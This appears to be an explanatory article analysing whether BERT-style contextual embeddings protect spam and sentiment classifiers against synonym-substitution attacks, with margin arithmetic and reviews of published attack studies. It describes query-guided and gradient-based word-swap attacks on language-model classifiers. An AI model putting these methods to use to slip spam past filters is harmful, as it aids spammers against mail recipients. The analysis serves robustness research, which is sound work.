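# BERT-style contextual embeddings as a defence against word substitution in text classifiers

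## Word substitution attacks and the features classifiers use

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as spam or legitimate for an email, or positive or negative for a film review. In a word substitution attack, someone replaces words in the text, usually with near-synonyms, to change the classifier's label without changing the one a human reader would give. For example, if a spam filter treats "prize" as strong evidence of spam but not "award", a spammer can write "award" instead and may get the same offer delivered.

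In 2018 researchers at Google released BERT, a language model that represents each word by a vector (a list of numbers) computed from the whole text it appears in. Two words that serve the same function in the same sentence might then get similar vectors, and a classifier built on those vectors might assign the same label when one word replaces the other. Whether it does depends on how the classifier turns words into numbers and how much the attacker knows about it.

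Spammers reworded their messages long before BERT. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) describes how spammers wrote "vi@gra" once filters associated "Viagra" with spam, and added words that filters associated with legitimate mail. Researchers still test filters against spelling tricks, and *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) covers odd spacing, inserted characters and homoglyphs (characters that look alike to a person but have different codes). A synonym swap differs from these tricks because it leaves the message in ordinary, correctly spelt words. A filter can do well against misspellings and badly against synonyms, or the reverse, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

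### Features that count words

The simplest way to turn a message into numbers is the bag-of-words. The designer fixes a vocabulary, gives each word one coordinate, and records how often each word occurs, ignoring word order. "Free entry: claim your free prize" becomes 2 for "free", 1 each for "entry", "claim", "your" and "prize", and 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. Some designers also ignore repeats. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) contrasts the filters SpamBayes and DSPAM, which record only whether a word appears, with POPFile, which counts every occurrence.

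The filter then multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. Lowd and Meek show that two common kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, both come down to a set of weights and a threshold. In naive Bayes the weight of a word compares its frequency in the two kinds of mail:

weight(word) = log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

A word that occurs in 5% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate messages gets a weight of ln 50, or about 3.9. A word that is more common in legitimate mail gets a negative weight. The filter blocks a message when the sum of its word weights exceeds a threshold, and the difference between the two is the message's margin. To get a blocked message through, an attacker has to lower the sum by at least the margin.

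TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) keeps the same coordinates but gives more weight to rare words. In its usual form, it multiplies the count of a word by log(N/n), where N is the number of training messages and n is the number that contain the word. With 1,000 training messages, a word found in 500 of them gets a factor of 0.7 and a word found in 10 gets 4.6. This helps classification because common words like "your" do little to distinguish spam from other messages.

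Neither scheme encodes meaning. "Prize" and "award" have separate coordinates and are as unrelated as "prize" and "Tuesday". A replacement outside the vocabulary has no coordinate, so the filter ignores it.

### Static embeddings

Word2Vec and GloVe, which predate BERT, give each word a vector, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers, learned from the words that often occur near it in a large body of text. Words that occur near similar words get similar vectors. A classifier can take the average of the vectors of all the words in a message as its input, and swapping a word for one with a similar vector then changes the average only slightly.

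These embeddings are static, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence, so "free" has the same vector in "free entry" and "are you free tonight". A more important weakness for synonym swaps is that words with different meanings can have similar vectors. *Attacks in NLP*, a set of lecture slides (姜, 2022), gives the example of "east", which is close to "west" and "north" in the GloVe space. The slides also show a correction called counter-fitting, which uses lists of synonyms and antonyms to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart.

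### How BERT turns a message into one vector

BERT produces contextual embeddings, in which the vector for a word depends on all the words in the text. It first splits the text into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 whole words and fragments. Developers build this vocabulary, called WordPiece, by merging short pieces into longer ones. According to *Between words and characters* (2021), they choose merges that raise the likelihood of the training text under a simple language model. To split a word, the program takes the longest entry that matches its beginning, then does the same with the rest. Song, Salcianu and colleagues call this longest-match-first in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (2020).

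A bag-of-words model can drop a rare synonym entirely, whereas a BERT-style model splits it into fragments that are in its vocabulary. For example, if the vocabulary held "free" and the fragment "bie" but not "freebie", then "freebie" would enter the model as those two pieces. The fragments may, however, have little to do with the word's meaning.

BERT builds a starting vector for each piece by adding a vector for the piece itself, one for its position and one for which of two text segments it belongs to. In the base version of BERT, these vectors have 768 numbers, and a text can have at most 512 pieces. At this stage, the piece's own vector is the same in every sentence, much as in a static embedding.

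Context comes in through attention, the operation around which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer, the type of network that BERT uses. From the vector of each piece, the network computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one piece with the keys of all the pieces, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

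Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the pieces, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. If the scaled scores for "prize" against the three words in "claim your prize" were 1, 0 and 2, the weights would be 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so about a third of the result for "prize" would come from its neighbours. The network then adds this result to the vector it started from, which keeps the word's own identity in the sum.

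Base BERT has 12 layers, and each runs attention 12 times in parallel with different learned weights. In the textbook chapter *Masked Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) stress that attention in BERT covers the words on both sides of a position, whereas earlier language models of this type used only the words to the left. By the last layer, every output vector depends on every piece of the message, so swapping one word also changes the vectors of the others.

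The weights come from training on about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the pieces in each sequence at random and trained the network to predict them from its output at those positions. The mask symbol does not occur in the real text people later use the model on, so they masked only 80% of the chosen pieces, replaced 10% with a random piece and left 10% unchanged. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "lunch was delicious" may become "lunch was [MASK]" or "lunch was gasp".

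Masked-word training makes similar vectors for synonyms likely in many contexts, because near-synonyms fit the same blanks, but it does not guarantee them. Words with opposite meanings often fit the same blanks too. Both "delicious" and "awful" can complete "lunch was ___", and 姜's slides show candidates for the masked verb in "I highly recommend it" that include both "appreciated" and "doubt". The model is also trained to predict the exact original piece, even when that piece is still in place, which rewards vectors that preserve the difference between "prize" and "award".

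The last step reduces the output vectors to one vector for the whole text. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, report two usual choices. One is the output vector at CLS (for "classification"), an extra symbol that BERT puts in front of every input, and the other is the mean of all the output vectors. They made the mean their model's default and also tried taking the largest value in each coordinate. No masking happens at this stage, as *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) notes, so the vector reflects the complete text.

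The choice matters because the CLS vector was used during pre-training to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that it is not a meaningful sentence representation without further training.

### Encoder and head, frozen and fine-tuned

The encoder is the language model that turns text into a vector, and the classification head is the smaller classifier that turns the vector into a label. Devlin and colleagues use a single layer as the head, with one row of weights per label. With two labels, spam and legitimate, and a vector of 768 numbers, the head has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, compared with 110 million in the encoder. The head computes a score for each label, and the margin is the difference between the two scores.

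A frozen encoder keeps its pre-trained weights, and training on the spam labels changes only the head. Devlin and colleagues point out that this saves computation, because a developer computes the vectors once and can then try many lightweight classifiers on them. A fine-tuned encoder is trained further on the classification task, which adjusts all the weights together. *Spam Detection Using BERT* (2022) describes a fine-tuned filter that consists of base BERT with one fully connected layer on top.

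With a frozen encoder, the distance between the "prize" message and its synonym-swapped "award" version is fixed before training on the spam labels, and the head can only learn how much weight to give each coordinate. Fine-tuning can increase or decrease this distance. If "prize" occurs only in the spam half of the training messages and "award" occurs in both halves, training on the labels can push the representations of the two words apart.

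### What the attacker knows

Lowd and Meek distinguish passive attacks, in which the spammer gets no feedback from the filter and has to guess which words are harmful, from active attacks, in which the spammer sends test messages and sees which ones the filter blocks. Word substitutions can be divided the same way. An attacker makes a model-independent swap by taking a word from a thesaurus or word list without consulting the classifier, and a query-guided swap by trying candidates on the classifier and keeping those that change its score.

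Lowd and Meek's active attacker can query the classifier but sees only the label. An attacker who also sees the score can tell that a word swap helped even if the label stays the same, for example when the probability of spam falls from 96% to 81%. Query access may be hard to get, because the spammer must be a user of the targeted filter.

An attacker with the full weights can use the gradient, the rate at which the classifier's error changes with each word's vector, to estimate which replacement will do the most damage without trying them all. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. The assumption is somewhat less unrealistic for BERT, because Devlin and colleagues published the pre-trained weights. A spammer who correctly guesses that a filter uses frozen BERT already has the encoder and lacks only the classification head.

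### Measuring an attack

In a hypothetical test set of 100 spam and 900 legitimate messages, the attacker rewrites only the spam that the filter caught.

| Messages | Blocked | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Spam before the attack (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Spam after the attack (100) | 54 | 46 |
| Legitimate (900) | 18 | 882 |

Recall, the share of spam that the filter blocks, falls from 90% to 54%. Attack success rate is the share of initially correctly classified texts whose label the attack changes, here 36 of 90, or 40%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all texts still classified correctly after the attack. On the spam alone, this equals recall after the attack, 90% × (1 − 40%) = 54%.

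Plain accuracy over all 1,000 messages falls only from 97.2% to 93.6%, because most of the messages are legitimate and the attack doesn't change them. A filter that delivered everything would score 90%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of spam blocked and the share of legitimate mail delivered. It falls from (90 + 98) / 2 = 94% to (54 + 98) / 2 = 76%, while the filter that delivers everything gets 50%.

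Figures from different experiments can also be hard to compare if the experiments use different thresholds or allow different numbers of rewrites per message. A lower threshold blocks more spam, rewritten or not, but also more legitimate mail, so recall under attack means little without the false positive rate, the share of legitimate messages blocked (18 of 900 here, or 2%). An attack that makes one random rewrite of each message is milder than one that tries hundreds and succeeds if any of them gets through.

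### The claim under test

Contextual embeddings are supposed to keep a classifier's verdict stable when someone swaps a word for a synonym. It would be good evidence for this if a filter using them kept its recall and balanced accuracy under swaps that make a word-counting filter fail on the same messages, at a similar false positive rate. The swaps have to change words that affect the verdict, since changing a word that a filter gives no weight has no effect on it. To show that the defence works against a spammer who can test messages, the result would also need to hold for query-guided swaps as well as random ones.

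A high attack success rate from a few valid swaps would be evidence against the claim. A swap is valid if human judges accept that it preserves the meaning of the text. Validity matters because a thesaurus can turn "free call" into "liberated shout". That changes the message, so a classifier that then changes its label may not have made a mistake.

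## What a synonym swap does to the feature vector

Word-counting filters and BERT's usual head both compute a linear score from the text's vector h, with weights w and a constant b:

score = w · h + b

A positive score means spam and a negative one means legitimate. In a word-counting filter, b is the negative of the threshold. In BERT's classification head, w is the row of weights for spam minus the row for legitimate.

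### The margin condition

A swap changes h to h + Δh, and so changes the score by w · Δh. The label cannot change if

|w · Δh| < |w · h + b|

The right-hand side is the margin. The condition holds because adding a number to the score can reverse its sign only if that number is at least as large as the score in absolute value. It is stricter than necessary, since a swap can also raise a spam message's score, and then the label stays the same however large the change is.

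The left-hand side depends on direction as well as distance. It equals ‖w‖ × ‖Δh‖ × |cos θ|, where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and θ is the angle between w and Δh. A swap that moves the vector at right angles to w doesn't change the score, however large the move. Base BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and in a space with that many dimensions most directions are nearly at right angles to w. For a random direction, |cos θ| is typically about 1/√768, or 0.04, so a move of the same length directly against w changes the score about 28 times as much. An attacker who can find swaps that move the vector in that direction therefore needs a much smaller change than one who picks synonyms blindly.

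### Word counts and static averages

In a bag-of-words, replacing "prize" with "award" subtracts 1 from one coordinate and adds 1 to another. The score changes by

w · Δh = w(award) − w(prize)

Swapping one vocabulary word for another always moves the vector by the same distance, √2. If "award" replaces "prize" but is outside the vocabulary, the classifier's score changes by −w(prize), and the message loses all the evidence that "prize" supplied. The same happens in a filter that records only whether a word appears, if "award" was already in the message.

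TF-IDF multiplies each weight by the word's rarity factor, so the change becomes w(award) × idf(award) − w(prize) × idf(prize). Many implementations then rescale the vector to length 1, so a swap also changes the other coordinates slightly, because it changes the vector's length before rescaling.

With the average of static vectors, a swap in a message of n words moves the feature vector by

Δh = (v_new − v_old) / n

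The score of such a classifier is the average of w · v over the words, plus b. The classifier is still a word-counting filter in which each word's weight is w · v, but training no longer sets each weight separately, so words with similar vectors get similar weights. A word that never occurred in the spam training data also has a weight if the embedding includes it.

Dividing by n shrinks the effect of one swap, but it doesn't protect the classifier, because it shrinks every other word's contribution to the margin by the same factor.

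### Contextual features

If the features are the mean of BERT's output vectors, and the attacker swaps the word at position j, the feature vector moves by

Δh = (1/n) [ (h′ⱼ − hⱼ) + Σ (h′ᵢ − hᵢ) ]

where the sum runs over all the other positions i. The term outside the sum is the difference between the new word's output vector and the old one's. The sum is the disturbance to the words that the attacker left alone, which is zero for static embeddings. Both depend on the whole message and pass through 12 layers of attention, so there is no closed form. The only way to find out what a swap does is to run the encoder on both versions. If the classifier uses the CLS vector instead of the mean, Δh is the change in that one vector, and the swapped word affects it only through attention.

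### One message, three kinds of features

In this example, an attacker changes "prize" to "award" in the message "claim your free prize". The numbers are invented, and the vectors have two coordinates to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose a bag-of-words filter assigns weights of 1.2 to "claim", 0.1 to "your", 1.5 to "free", 2.6 to "prize" and 0.4 to "award", with a threshold of 4. The score for "claim your free prize" is 5.4 − 4 = 1.4. Replacing "prize" with "award" changes the score by 0.4 − 2.6 = −2.2, to −0.8, so the filter delivers the message.

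For the static average, let w = (2, 3) and b = −1.85.

| Word | Static vector | w · v |
|---|---|---|
| claim | (0.6, 0.4) | 2.4 |
| your | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.8 |
| free | (0.8, 0.2) | 2.2 |
| prize | (0.9, 0.6) | 3.6 |
| award | (0.7, 0.6) | 3.2 |

The original message averages 9.0 / 4 = 2.25 and scores 0.40. The swap lowers the average by (3.6 − 3.2) / 4 = 0.10, and the message is still spam.

For the contextual encoder, every output vector changes.

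| Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| claim | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.65, 0.30) |
| your | (0.50, 0.30) | (0.45, 0.35) |
| free | (0.80, 0.40) | (0.65, 0.45) |
| prize → award | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.70, 0.70) |
| Mean | (0.70, 0.40) | (0.6125, 0.45) |

The synonym swap moves the mean token vector by Δh = (−0.0875, 0.05). How much this changes the score depends on the classifier head. A linear head with w = (2, 3) and b = −2.3 gives the original message a score of 0.3, and the swap changes it by −0.175 + 0.15 = −0.025, to 0.275. A head with w = (3, −2) and b = −1 has a weight vector of the same length and also gives the original a score of 0.3, but the swap changes it by −0.2625 − 0.1 = −0.3625, to −0.0625, so the message is now classified as legitimate instead of spam. About two thirds of that change comes from the vectors for "claim", "your" and "free", although the attacker did not replace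 those words.

| Features | Score before | Change | Change ÷ margin | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 1.40 | −2.20 | 157% | Legitimate |
| Static average | 0.40 | −0.10 | 25% | Spam |
| Contextual, w = (2, 3) | 0.30 | −0.025 | 8% | Spam |
| Contextual, w = (3, −2) | 0.30 | −0.3625 | 121% | Legitimate |

The scores are on different scales, so only the ratio of change to margin can be compared across rows. The two contextual rows have identical features and differ only in the classifier head, so the stability of an encoder's vectors alone doesn't determine whether the label stays the same.

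### Why context should help

When BERT predicts a masked piece, it compares a vector o, computed from the surrounding words, with the vector of each piece in its vocabulary. The ratio of the probabilities of two candidates is then

log [ P(prize | context) / P(award | context) ] = o · (v_prize − v_award) + constant

If the two words fit the same blanks about equally well, the left-hand side hardly varies between contexts. The difference v_prize − v_award must then be nearly at right angles to the directions in which o varies, and the simplest way to achieve that is to make the two vectors similar. BERT uses the same table of vectors for its input, so the two words also enter the network with similar vectors. Attention then adds information from the neighbouring words, which are the same in both versions of the message.

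Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's output vector depends on its surroundings. He ran sentences from a set of text-similarity benchmarks through BERT and two other language models, ELMo and GPT-2. For each word that appeared in at least five contexts, he compared its vectors across those contexts using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity fell in the higher layers, which means that the vectors there depended more on context.

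Ethayarajh also measured how well one fixed vector could replace all of a word's contextual vectors. After he subtracted the share of variance that a single direction explains for randomly chosen words, the best fixed vector explained less than 5% of the variance on average, in every layer of all three models. Two occurrences of one word were still more similar than two different words, so the word itself matters, and the rest of the variance can't all be attributed to context.

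The same study has some evidence on synonyms. Ethayarajh reduced each word's contextual vectors to the one fixed vector that captured most of their variation, and tested these fixed vectors on SimLex-999, a benchmark of word similarity. The vectors from BERT's first layer scored 0.315 and GloVe's scored 0.194, so BERT seems to represent similarity better than GloVe, a static embedding. But the vectors from BERT's last layer, the one classifiers normally use, scored only 0.233.

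Ethayarajh also found that in almost every layer the vectors occupied a narrow cone, so even random pairs of words had a cosine similarity above zero. If random pairs averaged 0.99, a similarity of 0.95 would be low. A high cosine after a synonym swap is therefore reassuring only if it is higher than the cosine for unrelated texts.

### Antonyms fit the same blanks

The masked-word argument also applies to opposites, since only contexts that reveal the speaker's opinion push the vectors of "delicious" and "awful" apart. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a paper on building a Turkish synonym graph, reviews earlier work on this problem. It reports that words that share contexts, such as "hot" and "cold" or "cat" and "dog", can be as similar under cosine as real synonyms, and that the problem persists in transformer embeddings, even those trained on large sets of matching and non-matching texts.

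A defended classifier should keep its label when "free" becomes "complimentary" and may need to change it when "free" becomes "expensive". If both swaps move the feature vector about equally far, a classifier that keeps its label under synonym swaps may just be insensitive to single-word changes in general.

Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, measured both kinds of swap. They sampled 1,200 words from the lexical database WordNet and had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of sentences around them that differed by a synonym, an antonym or an added negation. The table shows the average angle, in degrees, between the two sentences' vectors for four of the seven models they tested. SBERT and SimCSE are smaller encoders trained to give similar sentences similar vectors, while LLaMA3 and OpenELM are larger models built to generate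 text. The last column is for sentences that use the same word in different senses, and gives an idea of the angle between texts with little in common.

| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Negation | Paraphrase | Same word, other sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 18.13 | 27.21 | 38.48 | 42.59 | 75.49 |
| SimCSE | 9.39 | 21.00 | 26.75 | 26.16 | 57.81 |
| LLaMA3 | 12.40 | 17.04 | 21.84 | 27.17 | 52.49 |
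| OpenELM | 8.58 | 9.88 | 13.01 | 20.05 | 28.77 |

Synonyms moved the vector less than antonyms in all seven models, so the embeddings carry some information about meaning. The antonym angle is 2.2 times the synonym angle in SimCSE but only 1.15 times in OpenELM. OpenELM also has the smallest synonym angle in the table, but this doesn't necessarily mean it is more stable, because its vectors are close together in general. A synonym swap moves the vector by 30% of the distance to a sentence with another sense in OpenELM, compared with 16% in SimCSE.

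The paraphrase results are less encouraging. Paraphrases moved the vector further than antonyms did in every model, even though a paraphrase keeps the meaning and an antonym reverses part of it. This is most likely because a paraphrase changes many words and an antonym only one. Mahajan and colleagues likewise suggest that a high overlap of words hides small but important differences. The table reports averages, so it doesn't show how far the worst synonym in each sentence moves the vector, and it doesn't include plain BERT without similarity training.

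*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) presents test cases for embeddings that mostly reflect word overlap. One starts with "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it" and a paraphrase, "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it". A program then negates the original, giving "But you don't need to get somebody like Warren to do it". The negated version shares nearly all its words with the original and the paraphrase shares few, so such an embedding will place the original closer to its negation than to its paraphrase.

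*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using SONAR, a sentence encoder, and a long sentence about grants that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two versions. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. One sentence pair can't show how common this is, but it shows that a change of emphasis can move a vector further than a reversal of meaning.

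A classifier may still be able to tell synonyms from antonyms when cosine similarity can't, because a linear head can weight some directions more than others, while cosine similarity treats them all alike. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that in Pythia, a family of language models, cosine similarity separated synonyms from antonyms slightly at the input and not at all in later layers. Yet linear classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors could identify antonymy even in small models, and almost perfectly in the larger model Llama. Synonymy was harder to identify, but the classifiers did so reliably in large models. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (2026) plots the difference vectors of synonym and antonym pairs, the word-level equivalent of Δh, and finds patterns that appear with Euclidean distance but not with cosine distance.

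A head could therefore learn to ignore the directions in which synonyms differ and respond to those in which antonyms differ. Whether it does depends on the training labels, which may not teach it to treat "prize" and "award" alike. Developers can also train the encoder to produce more similar vectors for synonyms, which changes Δh and leaves the head less to learn.

### Disturbed neighbours and broken words

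Mahajan and colleagues also replaced a word with a synonym and measured how far this turned the output vector of an unchanged word later in the sentence. The average angle was 10.74° in SBERT, 9.87° in SimCSE and just over 15° in LLaMA3. Placing a word in a sentence instead of feeding it to SBERT alone turned its vector by about 46°, so one synonym elsewhere in the sentence has roughly a quarter of that effect. The shifts in the unchanged words' vectors would be harmless if they were in unrelated directions and cancelled out in the mean, but if they were all in the same direction, as in the invented example, their combined effect could be larger than that of the swapped word itself.

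Rare synonyms disturb the feature vector further when BERT splits them into pieces. Suppose the attacker replaces "prize" with a synonym that splits into three pieces. The message now has six pieces instead of four, excluding special symbols, and the synonym accounts for half of the mean instead of a quarter. Any words after it also move two positions to the right, so their starting vectors change before attention is applied. An attacker who uses a thesaurus will produce such splits without trying, because a thesaurus doesn't rank its entries by how often they occurred in BERT's training text.

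### Does attention contain the damage?

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, argue that attention limits how far a change in one word spreads. In their notation, the score that determines how much attention word i pays to word j is

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼ

where x is a word's input vector and W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. If the attacker changes one word by Δx, each other word has only one score that changes, namely its score for that word. The change equals xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ Δx. If the word vectors point in many different directions, few of them will line up with the fixed vector W_Q W_Kᵀ Δx, so most scores will barely change.

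Their theorem makes this precise for vectors spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. If Δx has length at most δ, the expected change in a score is at most

‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ δ / √d

With d = 768, the divisor is about 28. A recurrent network, the main alternative at the time, has no such limit because it reads the text one word at a time and carries its state forward, so changing one word alters everything after it.

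Ethayarajh's narrow cone is a problem for this argument because vectors in a cone share a large component. If that component lines up with W_Q W_Kᵀ Δx, the scores of all the words change together. The assumption is probably closest to true at the input, where Ethayarajh found the cone to be wider than in most later layers. The theorem also covers only the scores. Even if every attention weight stayed fixed, a word attending to the swapped word with weight 0.2 would still take on a fifth of the change in the swapped word's value vector. Hsieh and colleagues report that the disturbance was confined to a few positions after the first layer but gradually spread to the whole sequence in later layers.

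They then tested the claim on positive and negative Yelp reviews, comparing fine-tuned BERT with an LSTM (a common type of recurrent network) and a small three-layer BERT without pre-training. Each attack replaced one word in each of 100 reviews that all the models had classified correctly. One attack, a query-guided swap, used a synonym list and tried every synonym of every word in turn until the label changed. A stronger attack found the word that mattered most to the classifier and searched the whole vocabulary for a replacement that changed the sentence vector as little as possible.

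| Replacement | LSTM | BERT | Small BERT, no pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Synonym from a list | 27% | 6% | 15% |
| Any word, smallest change in sentence vector | 78% | 50% | 53% |

The figures are attack success rates. The synonym row, with 6% for BERT and 27% for the older network, is the best evidence in this study that a BERT classifier withstands single synonym swaps better. The result for the small BERT suggests that both attention and pre-training contribute, but that model also differs from the full one in size and was less accurate on unmodified reviews (87.3% against 93.7%). A less accurate model may have smaller margins, in which case the same Δh would change more labels.

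Hsieh and colleagues measured how far the stronger attack moved each model's feature vector relative to the vector's original length, ‖Δh‖ / ‖h‖. The average was 0.83 for the LSTM and 0.56 for BERT. BERT's vector moved less, as they predicted, but changing one word still moved it by more than half its length on average. The attack picks replacements separately for each model, so the two averages aren't based on identical swaps. Many of the replacements also weren't synonyms. For example, one changed "I truly enjoyed my visit" to "I truly jammed my visit".

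BERT's advantage over the LSTM was much smaller on MultiNLI, a harder task in which the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Substitutions from the synonym list succeeded in 56% of cases against BERT and 63% against the LSTM. A single word often determines whether one sentence follows from another, so a vector that barely changes under a swap would be of little use for this task.

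### Swaps from BERT's own neighbourhoods

If closeness in BERT's vector space protected a classifier, replacing a word with a near neighbour in that space should be a poor attack. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested something close to this. It used pre-trained BERT to compute contextual vectors for a set of common words, each in up to 100 Wikipedia sentences. To attack a word in a review, it computed the word's vector in that review and took as candidates the words that occurred often among the nearest neighbours. This separates a word's senses, so "experienced" has neighbours like "encountered" when it is a verb and "skilled" when it is an adjective.

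The attacker in this study has the classifier's full weights and uses them to search for a small shift e* in the input vectors that minimises

‖e*‖ + c × (score of the correct label − best score of any other label)

where c sets the balance between the two goals. The part in brackets is the margin, so the search looks for the shortest move that uses it up. The program then replaces words with the candidates closest to the shifted vectors.

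Replacing words with BERT's neighbours changed the label in 91.3% of cases for a BERT classifier that assigned Yelp reviews one to five stars, with 4.7% of the words replaced. Synonyms from WordNet changed it in 84.6% of cases, with 6.7% of the words replaced. On SNLI, a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, the label changed in 90.2% of cases with BERT's neighbours and 53.8% with WordNet. In one example, changing "experienced sales rep" to "skilled sales rep" turned the prediction from the most negative rating to the most positive.

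The Yelp figure looks worse than it would for a spam filter because the classifier predicts star ratings. It was right only 70.6% of the time before the attack, and a shift from four stars to five counts as a success. But when Wang and colleagues required the label to move to the opposite end of the scale, the attack still succeeded 79.7% of the time, with 11.1% of the words replaced. The test is also limited because the candidates were neighbours in pre-trained BERT, and training on the reviews may have moved their vectors apart in the classifier. If so, distances measured before fine-tuning would be less reliable for a filter built on fine-tuned BERT.

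The comparison with recurrent networks gave the opposite result to Hsieh's. With contextual neighbours as candidates, the attack succeeded against an LSTM with an attention layer in 67.3% of cases and had to replace 15.1% of the words. One difference is that Hsieh and colleagues allowed a single replacement, while Wang and colleagues allowed several and used gradients to choose them. The effects of several swaps can add up. If five synonyms each use up just over a fifth of the margin, each passes the margin condition on its own, but together they change the label. In a 100-word review, 4.7% is about five words.

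## Synonym swaps chosen without consulting the classifier

An attacker who gets no feedback from a filter has to guess which words mark a message as spam. The simplest approach is to replace words at random. A better one is to collect some spam, list its most common words and replace those wherever they occur. The second approach is a much harder test of a filter. If three words mark a message as spam and an attacker replaces a random 23% of its words, the chance of replacing all three is about 0.23³, or 1%. An attacker with a good list of spam words could replace all three every time.

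### Random swaps in text messages

*Using BERT Encoding to Tackle the Mad-lib Attack in SMS Spam Detection* (Rojas-Galeano, 2021) tested random swaps on a public collection of 5,574 text messages, 747 of them spam. Rojas-Galeano named the attack after a game in which players replace the words of a story to make it absurd. A program fetched synonyms from dictionary.com for the 5,000 most frequent words in the collection, then tried to replace 5 or 10 randomly chosen words in each message. Many words had no synonym in the list, so 5 attempts produced 1.82 swaps per message on average and 10 attempts produced 3.34, or about 13% and 23% of the average message's 14.5 words.

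Rojas-Galeano split the collection at random into 60% for training, 20% for testing and 20% held out for the attack. He compared three kinds of features, each a vector of 768 numbers per message: the output of a frozen BERT encoder, bag-of-words and TF-IDF, the last two with 768-term vocabularies. For the attack, he used a linear support vector machine (SVM) with each kind of feature. Like the classifiers in the previous section, a linear SVM computes w · h + b. It is trained to find weights that leave a wide margin between the two classes.

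The table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over 30 repetitions.

| Features | Test set, no swaps | Held-out set, no swaps | 1.82 swaps | 3.34 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.3% | 96.6% | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| Bag-of-words | 93.8% | 54.9% | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| TF-IDF | 94.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The program altered the legitimate messages as well as the spam, which a spammer can't do, so the relevant figure for BERT is recall. It fell from 94.4% without swaps to 94.2% with 1.82 swaps and 93.0% with 3.34. The held-out set contains about 149 spam messages, so the heavier attack got roughly two more of them past the filter.

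The rest of the fall in balanced accuracy came from legitimate messages. BERT's false positive rate, calculated as 100% − (2 × balanced accuracy − recall), rose from 1.2% without swaps to 2.6% with 3.34 swaps. One possible reason is that clumsy wording looks like spam. For example, the program turned "a great & successful day" into "a great ampere victorious today". If odd wording moves a message's vector towards the spam side, BERT's recall may have stayed steady partly because the synonyms were poor, and better synonyms might get more spam past the filter.

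Random swaps also left many strong clues in place. In one message about loans, "refused" became "turn down" and "help" became "care", but "call free now" and the phone number stayed.

BERT may also be stable because spam messages tend to lie close to other spam in its vector space, presumably even when they share few words, so a reworded message may well stay near other spam. The evidence comes from a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which learns no weights and labels a message by the training messages whose vectors are closest to it. On the unmodified test set, it caught 87.9% of the spam with BERT's vectors, compared with 19.7% with bag-of-words and 10.8% with TF-IDF.

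### Word-counting filters that failed before the attack

Rojas-Galeano concludes that BERT resists the attack and that bag-of-words and TF-IDF are vulnerable to it. His figures don't support the second claim. Both word-counting filters were already close to chance (50%) on unaltered held-out messages, and the bag-of-words filter's balanced accuracy rose slightly when the program swapped words.

The bag-of-words filter caught 88.6% of the spam in the test set and 21.5% in the held-out set. He attributed the drop to out-of-sample terms, meaning words in the held-out messages that were absent from the training data. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because the test set is also a random 20% of the same collection and should contain about as many unfamiliar words.

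The errors on legitimate messages also count against his explanation. By the formula above, the bag-of-words filter blocked 1.0% of legitimate messages in the test set and 11.7% in the held-out set. A word without a coordinate adds nothing to the score, so a message full of unfamiliar words scores close to b. When most training messages are legitimate, b is normally on the legitimate side. Unfamiliar words should therefore make the filter miss spam, but they shouldn't make it block a share of legitimate messages about 12 times as high.

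A mismatch in feature extraction would explain both kinds of error. Bag-of-words software builds its vocabulary from the messages it is given. If the program built a new vocabulary from the held-out messages, the coordinate that stood for "free" in training might have stood for "friend" during the attack, and the SVM would have multiplied the word counts by weights meant for other words. BERT would not have had this problem because its vocabulary is fixed in advance. This explanation is inferred from the scores and could be checked against the code that Rojas-Galeano published.

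Whatever the cause, the experiment doesn't show how a working word-counting filter responds to random synonyms. *An Empirical Analysis of SMS Scam Detection Systems* (Salman, Ikram and Kaafar, 2022) provides some evidence. One of its attacks, Easy Data Augmentation, randomly deletes words, swaps their positions, adds synonyms or replaces words with synonyms. A bag-of-words SVM caught 80.9% of 225 spam messages before this attack and 79.1% after, a loss of four messages. BERT fell from 89.8% to 88.4%, a loss of three.

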